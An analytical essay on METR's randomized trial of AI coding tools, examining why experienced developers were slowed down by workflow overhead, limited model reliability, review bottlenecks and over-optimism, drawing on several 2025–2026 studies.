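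Based on the two percentages, the issue would have taken roughly 114 minutes if the developers had never had to wait and everything else had stayed the same. Slow responses alone therefore can't explain the result. Without any waiting, reviewing or cleaning up, the issue would have taken about 104 minutes, still no faster than working by hand. So prompting and idling seem to have taken up roughly as much time as the developers saved elsewhere.

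The recordings are only a rough guide to the whole trial. They average 68 minutes, while the average issue took two hours, partly because the labellers started with the shorter recordings. Short issues would exaggerate the overhead if every request takes some fixed amount of time, or understate it if long issues involve more failed attempts. Many developers also didn't record the small changes they made after a review, so some of the clean-up is probably missing.

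The 9% is also hard to attribute to a single explanation. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code they used, and careful maintainers would do that even if the code were always right. Time spent reading is therefore workflow overhead, while time spent repairing bad code also reflects a shortfall in the AI's capability. METR lists the 9% as evidence of low reliability, which it thinks contributed to the slowdown. It considers the effect of waiting unclear.

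Idling is separate from waiting and covers time when nothing happened on the screen. It is the most ambiguous category because a recording doesn't show whether a developer is thinking about the problem or looking at her phone. The blogger Goedecke suggests that coding with AI takes less mental effort, which makes it easier to multitask or zone out.

### When an attempt saves time

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how overhead and reliability combine. METR did not fit it to the trial.

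Suppose a developer makes one attempt at a task with AI before deciding whether to do it by hand. Let

- T be the time the task takes unaided,
- a the cost of the attempt, including prompting, waiting and judging the output,
- p the chance that she keeps the output, and
- c the time she then needs to clean it up.

She spends a whatever happens. With probability p she keeps the output and spends c as well. Otherwise she discards it and does the whole task by hand, which takes T. The expected time is therefore

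a + p·c + (1 − p)·T

This is less than T only if

p(T − c) > a

The left side is the time she can expect to save by keeping the output, and the right side is the time she spends finding out whether it is worth keeping. For a task with T = 100 minutes, a = 25 and c = 40, the averages are as follows.

| Chance of keeping the output (p) | Attempt | Clean-up | Work by hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
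| 0.3 | 25 | 12 | 70 | 107 minutes |
| 0.44 | 25 | 18 | 56 | 99 minutes |
| 0.7 | 25 | 28 | 30 | 83 minutes |

The break-even point is p = 25/60, or about 0.42. The developers in METR's trial accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, so the table includes that value. But an acceptance rate isn't the same as p, since a single issue can involve many suggestions.

In this example, AI saves the developer an hour, minus the time spent on the attempt, whenever she keeps its output, but it can still slow her down on average. She would correctly remember the successes as savings. If she expects to keep the output 70% of the time but keeps it only 30% of the time, she will expect to save an average of 17 minutes per attempt and instead lose 7.

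When using AI already takes longer on average than writing the code by hand, retrying after a failure adds to the expected time. If the chance of success is 0.3, allowing a second attempt raises the developer's expected total from 107 minutes to 112. Allowing up to five attempts raises it to 119, even if the chance of success stays the same after each failure. One METR participant said he wasted at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before he undid all the changes and wrote the code himself.

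The model ignores how a failed attempt can affect the work that follows. It can point the developer to the right part of the code or send her in the wrong direction. If a failed attempt cut the remaining work from 100 minutes to 85, trying AI first would save a few minutes on average even at p = 0.3. The model also assumes that she does nothing useful while she waits, and it leaves out the time of whoever reviews her work.

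### Distraction and sunk costs

Quentin Anthony, who leads model training at the AI company Zyphra, took part in the trial, working on GPT-NeoX, a library for training language models. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports that he took 38% less time with AI, which makes him one of the four developers with an estimated speedup. He contributed only ten issues, so the standard error on the log scale would be about 0.4, and his estimated saving is only a little larger on that scale. This makes his result less informative than his account of how developers lose time.

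In *Unpacking METR's findings*, an Engineering Enablement podcast interview, Anthony says he used a chat program instead of Cursor because he wanted to control exactly what text each model received. The program let him switch between models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

He thinks reasoning models have made waiting much worse. OpenAI's o3 took 15 or 20 seconds to answer, long enough to lose a developer's attention but too short for most other work. He blocks social media during working hours and writes short emails while he waits. When he needs to concentrate, he instead uses the time to check whether he asked the right question and think about what to ask next.

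This suggests that the 4% figure for waiting may understate the time lost to slow responses. If a developer picks up her phone during a 20-second wait and puts it down five minutes later, most of those five minutes would look like idling rather than waiting on the recording. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, the participant who browsed social media while prompts ran in his ordinary work had since found that Cursor can ring a bell when the output is ready, and he expected this to recover much of the lost time.

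Anthony also describes how time already spent prompting can make it hard to stop. After half an hour of trying to get an AI model to write low-level code for a graphics processor, a developer can spend another half-hour on it or accept that the first was wasted and start by hand. He recommends a limit of about ten minutes. In the calculation above, a limit that cut the time spent on an attempt from 25 minutes to 10 would lower the break-even point from 0.42 to 0.17. It would probably also lower the chance of success, but even if p fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the expected total time would fall from 107 minutes to 98.

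Long conversations also take time to manage. Anthony finds that models perform worse as a chat fills up with irrelevant material, so he has a model summarize the discussion and starts a new chat with the summary. The jsdom maintainer had a similar problem with his batch of tests. Once he had refined his prompt, the agent could produce three or four tests in a row that needed no changes, but then it would go wrong, and he had to restart the session and paste the prompt back in.

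These are recollections from people who knew the trial's result, and nobody has tested whether a ten-minute limit would have made the other participants faster. Anthony had not timed his work before METR did. But developers could reduce the kind of lost time he describes without a better model, unlike time lost to the model's limited capability.

### Longer waits with newer agents

The shares of time come from recordings of developers using early-2025 tools, and METR considers its data on newer tools unreliable. Later agents often take longer on each request, but the developer doesn't have to watch them.

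A senior developer quoted by Murphy-Hill and colleagues said that coding assignments often needed 5 to 10 prompts for clarification and several more to report errors, each followed by a wait of 10 to 15 minutes. The waits for clarification alone would add up to between 50 minutes and two and a half hours. The developer still found this useful, because the waits left time for reviewing other people's code, reading design documents or attending meetings. Whether such a developer is faster depends on how much of that other work gets done and how much time is lost in returning to the agent a dozen times.

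This comment comes from Microsoft, which gave its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and its own GitHub Copilot CLI, in early 2026. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools. They took active engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and compared their output over the previous 15 months with that of ten groups of colleagues who never used either. They then used this relationship and the non-users' output after the rollout to make the estimate.

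By this method, adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast this with research by He, Miller and colleagues on open-source projects that adopted Cursor, where an early rise in output faded within a few months.

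The main weakness is that the engineers chose for themselves whether to adopt an agent. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as though the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect. This shows that the two groups weren't already diverging, but some engineers may still have tried an agent in January because they were about to start a lot of coding.

A second analysis compares each engineer's weeks only with that engineer's other weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agent on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used it on five or more. Murphy-Hill and colleagues don't treat this as a causal effect, because an engineer who has a week full of small coding jobs will probably both use the agent more and merge more pull requests.

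The result is close to the 26% found in the randomized Copilot trials, and the same doubts apply about what a pull request is worth. The study also didn't measure quality or review time, and its authors work for a company that sells one of the two tools. They acknowledge both limitations. The study is decent evidence that agents raised the number of merged changes at Microsoft, but it doesn't show how much work those changes created for reviewers.

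### Review as a bottleneck

METR's trial did not count reviewers' time, so extra work for reviewers can't explain the 19% slowdown. That extra work could still cancel a team's gains even when the developers writing the code work faster.

Suppose a team writes 20 pull requests a week and has time to review 22. If AI increases the team's output by 24%, to about 25 a week, nearly three a week will go unreviewed. After four months the team will have a backlog of about 45, unless reviewers work longer, review less carefully or let some changes through unread.

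The broadest evidence on this comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses records covering about 700,000 workers at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. The companies were customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. They adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use difference-in-differences to compare adopters with companies that had not yet adopted AI or never did.

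After companies adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of resolved issues did not rise significantly, and the estimate rules out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether the issues had become bigger, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each one would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

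Reviews also took longer, more pull requests needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Chen and Stratton conclude that review became a bottleneck. In their model, AI affects both how fast developers write code and how good the code is, so reviewers can face more changes and more work on each one.

This explanation fits the data, but the gap may have other causes too. Resolving an issue takes planning, discussion and testing, and writing code faster doesn't speed these up. Writing longer code or splitting work into more pull requests would also raise output at the first stage without resolving more issues. The comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which is plausible but impossible to verify fully.

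Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found that the gains from AI shrank between writing code and releasing software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases than developers without AI. If all three figures describe the same developers, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as it did without AI (2.8 divided by 1.3). The researchers attribute the smaller gains to the stages that people still carry out, which come after most of the coding.

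Adoption of AI tools also coincided with more releases in popular app stores, but not with a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. This finding is less relevant to whether reviewing code is a bottleneck, because people have a limited appetite for new apps. Downloads could stay flat even if every release were excellent and reached the store without delay.

### A company that doubled its target

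*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a single company whose managers told staff to double their output with AI. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, and the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

The company kept up with the growth in pull requests mainly by having people review a smaller share of them. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If these shares cover the same period as the growth in volume, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

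To measure the burden of each change, the study compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. These differences are modest compared with the threefold rise in the number of pull requests, which was the reviewers' main problem.

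The effect on quality is less clear. Pull requests that undo an earlier change rose to an estimated 1.4 times their previous number per developer, while pull requests of all kinds rose to 1.8 times, so a smaller share of pull requests undid earlier changes. This is mildly reassuring, but the measure covers only mistakes that someone noticed and chose to undo. The pandas fix that broke covariance would not count, because the project asked for a further correction instead. Some errors may also take longer to find because fewer people are reading the code.

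The company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The paper warns that heavy review loads can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. But the developers it surveyed said that AI helped them review faster and better by drafting comments, explaining unfamiliar changes and showing them where to look first. AI may therefore relieve part of the review bottleneck it creates, at least where people trust it enough to act on its comments.

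### Where review did not take longer

In these studies, output grew more at the coding stage than at later stages. Chen and Stratton and the study of the 802 developers also found that changes made with AI spend longer in review. Microsoft's result is compatible with these findings. Its engineers got 24% more pull requests merged, so reviewers there must have had spare capacity or found a way to save time. If they prioritized adopters' work, though, colleagues without agents would have waited longer, and the estimated gain would be too high because those colleagues were the comparison group.

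Some evidence suggests that reviewing agents' code causes little or no delay. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared pull requests written by agents with those written by people, and found statistically significant but negligibly small differences in time to merge and number of comments. The time agents' pull requests took to merge also stayed fairly steady as projects went on. Even so, the idea of a review bottleneck is popular with programmers. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects posts with titles such as "AI Wrote the Code. Now Nobody Can Review It".

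*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) looked at projects where agents help review code. In projects that had adopted AI gradually, and in those that had adopted agents quickly, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents had shorter delays. In projects that had adopted language models quickly, reviews involving AI had longer delays. The study didn't assign agents at random, so the projects may have differed in other ways, but the split suggests that automated review doesn't reliably save time.

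Several things could explain why merge times differ only slightly despite the delays inside companies. Developers may choose tasks that suit agents, which would make the agents' changes easy to review. Time to merge also excludes unmerged pull requests, however long reviewers spent on them. And it measures elapsed time, so a change that waits three days for a ten-minute review looks slower than one that a reviewer spends two hours on right away.

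Comparing two kinds of pull request also misses any delay they share. If agents fill the queue, work written by people waits longer too, and both kinds could slow down equally. The 20% difference at the company with the doubled target could understate the full delay for the same reason. Chen and Stratton's comparison between companies can detect a shared delay because it includes companies that had not adopted agents. Their finding of longer reviews is therefore better evidence of how much agents slow a whole team than the similar merge times of agents' and people's pull requests.

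## What the tools could not do in large, familiar codebases

According to the capability explanation, METR's developers slowed down because the tools of early 2025 too often got changes wrong on the first attempt at the trial's issues, and the developers had to repair them.

### Code that developers rejected or rewrote

Becker and colleagues judge how reliable the tools were using Cursor's usage records and the exit survey, along with the screen recordings and the developers' comments. The usage records cover the 13 developers who got their Cursor subscriptions from METR. These developers accepted less than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. When they rejected one, they either tried again with a different prompt or undid the changes and gave up.

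The 44% acceptance rate is hard to interpret precisely. METR collected the number of lines that Cursor suggested and the number that developers accepted. If the rate is a share of lines, one long rejected rewrite would outweigh several short fixes that the developer kept. The rate also doesn't measure how much time developers spent on rejected suggestions, since they can dismiss some in seconds and may test others for half an hour first.

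Developers also had to edit the AI code they accepted. In the survey, none of the 16 said they usually used it unchanged. Nine (56%) reported that they often made major changes, and the other seven made minor ones, such as deleting comments or changing the formatting. METR's examples of major changes include deleting pieces of code, adding features and refactoring. The time spent editing can't be worked out from these answers, because a major change could be as quick as deleting an unwanted block or as slow as restructuring a module.

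Some of the repairs concerned the projects' standards more than errors. One developer had more to fix in "code conventions, code style", and another often simplified what the AI had written. In such cases the code may have worked and even passed its tests without being fit to merge, though it might have been used unchanged in a weekend project. The two rates therefore measure how often the output satisfied demanding maintainers, which is a harder test than whether it ran.

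### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Experienced developers rely on tacit context, the things they know about a project that its code and documentation don't explain. One participant compared the AI to a new contributor and complained that it put edits in the wrong place. In the stdlib punctuation bug, for example, an agent could correct the list of sentences in one function that uses the sentence splitter instead of fixing the splitter itself. Other functions that use the splitter would still get "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" wrong.

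Another participant described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility (keeping older programs or data working after the software changes). The developers knew what data would pass through the code, but the model lacked that information. An agent asked to simplify the function could easily delete the line, and if no test covered the old data, all the tests would still pass.

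The developer could warn the agent only if she remembered the line before writing her prompt, and describing every such case might take longer than making the change herself. The participant thought this kind of context was very hard to give to a model.

The problem is partly a lack of information. An excellent programmer who joined the project that morning might delete the same line. A stronger model might not do better unless it could find the reason for the line in the project's history or recognize that it should ask.

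### Large files and refactorings

Developers also reported that the tools had trouble with large amounts of code. In one case, Cursor failed to apply its edits properly and began changing unrelated parts of the file, which the developer blamed on the file's size. Another developer thought a refactoring had been too big for the AI, which introduced as many errors as it fixed. It also made strange changes elsewhere in the code that took time to find and remove.

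Refactoring is difficult because many parts of the code have to change consistently. Suppose a function gets a new argument and the project calls that function in 40 places. If an agent gets each call right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 40 right only about 45% of the time. Otherwise, the developer has to find usually one or two bad edits among dozens of good ones.

METR lists the size and complexity of the repositories as a likely cause of the slowdown. It bases this on comments like these and on a comparison with other trials, in which programmers wrote small new programs and finished sooner with AI. The comparison is fairly weak evidence because those trials differed from METR's in many other ways. Comparing large and small projects within METR's trial would not help much either, because all but one of the 11 named projects had a single participant. Any difference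 between projects could be due to the participants instead.

### The maintainer's advantage

A tool can slow down a maintainer and speed up a newcomer while producing the same code for both. Suppose prompting an agent, waiting for it and correcting its work takes anyone 60 minutes. A newcomer who would need two hours by hand finishes in half the time, while a maintainer who would need 50 minutes takes 20% longer. Some of the slowdown METR measured may therefore reflect how fast the developers were without AI.

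The developers' own ratings of their issues allow a rough test of this. For each issue, developers rated their previous experience with that type of task from 1 to 5, and their need for documentation and other outside resources from 1 to 3. The slowdown was larger on issues where they had more experience, and on those where they needed fewer outside resources.

METR calls this moderate evidence, which seems generous. Only half of the issues have ratings, so each group contains about 60 issues, and the standard error for each group would be around 0.16. A difference between two groups would have to be about as large as the gap between no slowdown and a 55% slowdown to be statistically significant.

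The paper's description of the resource ratings also appears to contain a mistake. It counts scores of 1 and 2 as a low need for outside resources, but on the form a 1 meant extensive use of documentation and a 3 meant working entirely from memory. The mistake is probably only in the wording, because the stated result agrees with the experience ratings and the interviews. If METR also swapped the groups in the analysis, the correct result for outside resources would be the reverse of the one it reports.

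Familiar issues may also have been quicker to fix, in which case prompting time could explain the pattern. Five minutes of prompting adds 25% to a 20-minute fix but only 4% to a two-hour job.

The developers' accounts suggest that familiarity mattered. One had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points when a developer saves or shares code, and thought the issue would have taken three more hours without AI. Another used Cursor to learn how to write a front-end test. Cursor also found a helper function that a developer hadn't known about in their own project. By contrast, one participant saw "no way" for agent mode to outdo the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code. Nobody timed the same work without AI, and the developers overestimated AI's benefit on average, so the three-hour estimate may be too high.

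### A one-hour model and two-hour issues

METR also tests what models can do without a developer's help. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete with 50% probability, where length is the time a human expert needs. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained enough for a program to score the result. METR estimates the length of most tasks by paying skilled contractors to do them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times.

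METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

METR (2026) estimates that h, the 50% horizon, is 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model METR's participants used most, with a confidence interval from 32 to 106 minutes. METR originally measured the model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, at about 15 minutes. Since that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is about 1 and the formula simplifies to h / (h + t). The issues in the trial took 2.0 hours on average. The model's predicted chance of success on a benchmark task of that length is 60 / (60 + 120), or one in three.

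Reliability falls off this early partly because longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a person. If it had a 50% chance of finishing an hour-long task, it would have an 80% chance of finishing a 19-minute one. Tasks that take people the same amount of time also vary in how hard they are for AI, so agents usually succeed only at lengths where nearly every task is easy for them.

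An AI tool's limitations slow people down mainly when they can't predict them. For example, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who could tell in advance which tasks it would always fail would lose very little time on them.

The comparison between benchmark tasks and issues also overstates the model's chances in one respect. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor, who lacks the context of someone familiar with the project. When METR tried issues from its own repositories, contractors took much longer than the maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. If a newcomer needed three times as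 long as the maintainer, an issue that takes the maintainer two hours would count as a six-hour task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of success would drop from 33% to about 14%.

The benchmark agents worked alone, whereas a developer can divide an issue into smaller pieces, correct the model halfway or keep the useful part of a failed attempt. The one-in-three figure therefore does not measure how often AI helped in the trial. Given that figure, though, it is unsurprising that developers could rarely hand over a whole issue.

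### From an hour to a working week

The 50% time horizon has grown quickly. The table gives METR's estimates from January 2026. The last two columns apply the simplified formula to every model, which is only an approximation because β can vary.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Chance on a two-hour task | Chance on a six-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 | 3% | 1% |
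| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 | 33% | 14% |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 | 64% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 | 73% | 47% |

In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A cut of that size would reduce Claude Opus 4.5's estimated chance of completing a two-hour task from 73% to about 68%.

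The estimates are less reliable for longer horizons, because there are few very long tasks and METR seldom has human times for them. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. By May, it had estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder, notes that only five of the 228 tasks were that long and gives a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

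METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 40 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. If the 80% horizon is still a quarter of the 50% horizon, it would now be around ten hours.

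Progress on tasks with clear goals may not carry over fully to old codebases. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of METR's update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Deciding where a change belongs in a project also takes judgement, though a misplaced bug fix is much easier to recognize than a poor research design.

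In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam makes a broader case against extrapolating from METR's measurements. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to score them. He points to OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, where the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a serious warning, but the data cover only a few months at one company. Staff may also give models messier work as they come to trust them more, which would hold down the measured task length even while the models improved.

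In METR's original tests, agents did worse on messier tasks, such as those with unclear feedback, than their length would predict. But between 2023 and early 2025, agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

### Newer agents in old code

There is little direct evidence from 2026 on agents in large, long-established projects. The available evidence suggests that missing context is still a practical problem, and that developers and researchers now deliberately try to provide that context.

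The simplest method is to keep a file of instructions in the repository for the agent to read. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) calls such files critical for agents to work well. They can contain the project's conventions, an explanation of how the repository is organized, plans for particular tasks and general tactics for solving problems. The paper leaves open how far agents follow these conventions and how much good instructions improve their results. A maintainer could use the file to explain the line kept for backwards compatibility, but she would have to think of including it, and somebody would have to keep the file up to date.

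*PRAXIS* (2026) describes a system for cases where nobody thinks to give an agent the tacit knowledge it needs, and the agent can't look it up because nothing indicates that it is missing. The system maps which functions in the project call which others, and attaches notes with confidence scores to the functions. When a task names a function, the system adds the notes for the functions that call it to the agent's starting instructions, leaving out any note below a set score. As the agent works, the system adds more notes to the results of the agent's tools. After new tasks, it can extract further notes and adjust the scores according to how well the tasks went.

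In the compatibility example, the agent could receive a note attached to an old function that depends on the line before it deletes anything, but only if earlier work on the project had produced such a note. The system shows that researchers still thought this kind of mistake worth preventing in August 2026, when models were far stronger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it doesn't show how often current agents make it.

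### The change between METR's two trials

If the tools slowed developers down because they weren't capable enough, better models should shrink the slowdown and eventually turn it into a speedup, and developers should reject fewer suggestions and make fewer major repairs to the generated code. The improvement should be smallest on issues that depend on unwritten knowledge, unless the tools also gain access to that knowledge.

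The results of METR's repeat trial fit the main prediction. Among returning developers, the estimate went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup. Over roughly the same period, the predicted chance of completing a two-hour benchmark task about doubled, from 33% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 64% with GPT-5, which METR added to its measurements the month the repeat trial began. In the previous section's hypothetical break-even example, raising the chance of keeping the output from 0.3 to 0.7 turned a 7% loss into a 17% saving. The models' progress was therefore large enough to produce such a change.

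But other things changed besides the success rate. Developers used agents more and could do other work while an agent ran, so they may have lost less time waiting, even on tasks that the older models could already do. They also had more practice with AI. The lower pay and the withheld tasks changed which work entered the trial, though these probably made the measured speedup smaller. The returning developers' result was also still compatible with no speedup.

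The new participants had a smaller speedup than the returning ones, though the difference could be due to chance. If large, mature codebases were a major obstacle for the tools, the new participants should have gained more, because some of their projects were smaller and newer.

Randomly assigning issues to an old model, a new model or no AI would separate the effect of better models from that of better habits, provided that the developers used the same editor and worked in the same way for every issue. A slowdown with only the old model would be strong evidence that the models' capability explained the difference. Researchers would have to run the trial while both models were still available. In January, METR could not re-estimate the time horizons of some older models because the companies that built them had already withdrawn them.

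## Why developers believed they were faster, and whether convincing outputs misled them

Weak tools and workflow overhead can explain how the developers lost time, but not why they failed to notice. Before the issues were randomly assigned, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. At the end of the trial they estimated that it had saved them 20%, although it had made the work take 19% longer. They were free to stop using AI on any issue, so a developer who noticed it slowing her down could have worked without it. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism among the five likely causes of the slowdown.

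People outside the trial were even further off. METR described the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, and asked them to forecast the result. On average, the economists expected AI to cut the time developers needed by 39%, and the machine-learning experts expected 38%. METR offered to pay more for accurate forecasts, but the difference was small. Most of the experts could earn at most $50, and a forecast of a 38% cut still earned about $20.

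### An error about AI, not about the work

The 24% and the 20% come from different kinds of question. METR calculated the 24% from the two forecasts developers made for every issue, dividing the average forecast time with AI by the average without it. The 20% comes from one exit survey question, which developers answered with a single number for the whole trial: 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if twice as slow, and 1 if it had made no difference. METR then averaged the answers, giving more weight to developers who had completed more issues. The exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last issue, so if the survey came at about the same time, some developers were answering from fairly old memories. The small drop from 24% to 20% is therefore poor evidence that the developers learned anything from the trial.

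Developers could tell long issues from short ones about equally well whether or not AI was allowed. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 on AI-allowed issues and 0.59 on AI-disallowed ones. But correlation doesn't measure consistent over- or underestimation, so a developer who always forecast half the true time would still have a perfect correlation.

The developers' forecasts were much less accurate for work with AI. Before any adjustment for difficulty, issues with AI allowed took an average of roughly 135 minutes, about 55% longer than the 87 minutes the developers had forecast for doing them with AI. Issues without AI took roughly 101 minutes, about 5% less than the 106 minutes forecast.

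Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found the same lopsided error in a study of 24 kinds of task that take under five minutes, such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medalists. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned members of another group to do the tasks with the chatbot or alone.

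| | Forecast without AI | Actual without AI | Forecast with AI | Actual with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | 106 minutes | about 101 minutes | 87 minutes | about 135 minutes |
| Yu and colleagues | 99 seconds | 93.7 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |

People predicted that the chatbot would save 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5, which could be due to chance. Another group predicted that help from another person would save only about 11 seconds, so the optimism was mostly specific to AI.

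METR's developers also had some sense of which issues suited AI. On the third of issues for which they forecast the largest savings (33% or more), AI did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. This is roughly what we would expect if they ranked the issues fairly well but were too optimistic about all of them. Overall, they expected issues to take 0.76 times as long with AI as without it, but the issues took 1.19 times as long, which is about 1.57 times the forecast. If every forecast were off by that factor, a forecast saving of 36% would turn out to be no saving.

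Each third contains only about 80 issues, and the standard error for the difference between two of these groups is around 0.2 on the log scale, so the pattern may be partly chance. If it is real, the developers could have avoided much of the slowdown by using AI only on issues where they expected it to cut the time by at least a third.

### Why experience corrected so little

A developer who completes an issue with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, or vice versa. In principle, she could compare her forecasts with her recorded times. Averaged across developers, that comparison would have shown that issues done with AI took much longer than forecast, but an individual developer would have had trouble seeing this.

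A developer with 15 issues could not reliably tell a 20% saving from a 19% slowdown, even if she analysed her records as carefully as METR did. The two are about 0.40 apart on the log scale, and the standard error for one developer's 15 issues is about 0.32. The participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* learned from METR that the estimate for his own work ran from 200% slower to 40% faster. He was not sure that this made his memory "unambiguously wrong", which is a fair point about one person. The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is much stronger for the group than for any one developer.

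Noise can't fully explain the developers' mistaken belief that AI had saved them time. If the 16 developers had judged only by their own results, some would have guessed too high and others too low, and their errors would have largely cancelled out. Their average guess was far too optimistic because they already expected AI to save them time, and the trial gave each of them only weak evidence against that expectation.

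A rough calculation shows how little such evidence should change a confident person's mind. Suppose a developer expects a 24% saving and is 95% sure that the true figure lies between 5% and 39%. On the log scale, her expectation has a standard deviation of about 0.115. She then completes 15 issues, which indicate a 19% slowdown with a standard error of 0.32. Bayes' rule weights each piece of information by one over its variance, which gives her own results a weight of

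0.115² / (0.115² + 0.32²) ≈ 0.11

She should move about 11% of the way from her forecast to her results, which lowers her estimate of the time saved from 24% to about 20%. The starting uncertainty was chosen to match what METR found, so the calculation doesn't prove that the developers reasoned this way. It does show that developers could remember their work accurately and still finish such a trial believing that AI saved them time, if they started with a mistaken forecast.

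If people mostly stick to their prior expectations, they should sometimes underestimate AI as well. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial where Copilot cut the time to write a web server by 55.8%, and notes that participants underestimated how much it had helped. So developers guessed too low when the saving was very large and too high when there was none. This fits the idea that results barely shift people's expectations, and it counts against any theory that using AI always makes people overrate it. However, these are only two trials, and Wittig and colleagues found that perceived effects were more positive than measured ones across the 45 papers and reports they reviewed.

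### Less effort, but not less time

Another proposal is that developers mistook easier work for faster work. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, give the most direct evidence that work can feel easier without taking less time. They timed 1,237 people on tasks with a hidden clock. Those who used AI rated the work 0.61 points less effortful on a seven-point scale, but their average time did not differ significantly. AI significantly reduced effort on 15 of the 24 tasks, but time on only three. The correlation between time and effort was just 0.26.

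The team suggests that lower effort may partly explain the overestimate. Its own design can't establish that, because the people who made the predictions hadn't done the tasks and could at most draw on how AI had felt on other occasions. In the larger paper, random assignment to AI again reduced effort. But in a separate study where people chose whether to use AI, those who worked alone reported slightly less effort than those who used it (1.99 against 2.11), perhaps because they kept the easiest tasks for themselves.

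The larger paper also reports a test of whether experience corrects the belief. Participants were randomly assigned to do two tasks with AI or alone, then chose how to do two more easy ones. Those who had just used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to think it was faster, although it had added about 10 seconds on easy tasks. Brief use therefore made people more wrong, which the account based on prior expectations does not predict. But how often people used AI in everyday life did not predict how badly they misjudged it, so the effect may wear off.

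Both papers come from the same team and use similar tasks, which members of the general public did in a minute or two. The experiments make it plausible that a programmer could find AI both restful and slow, but they can't show that METR's developers did.

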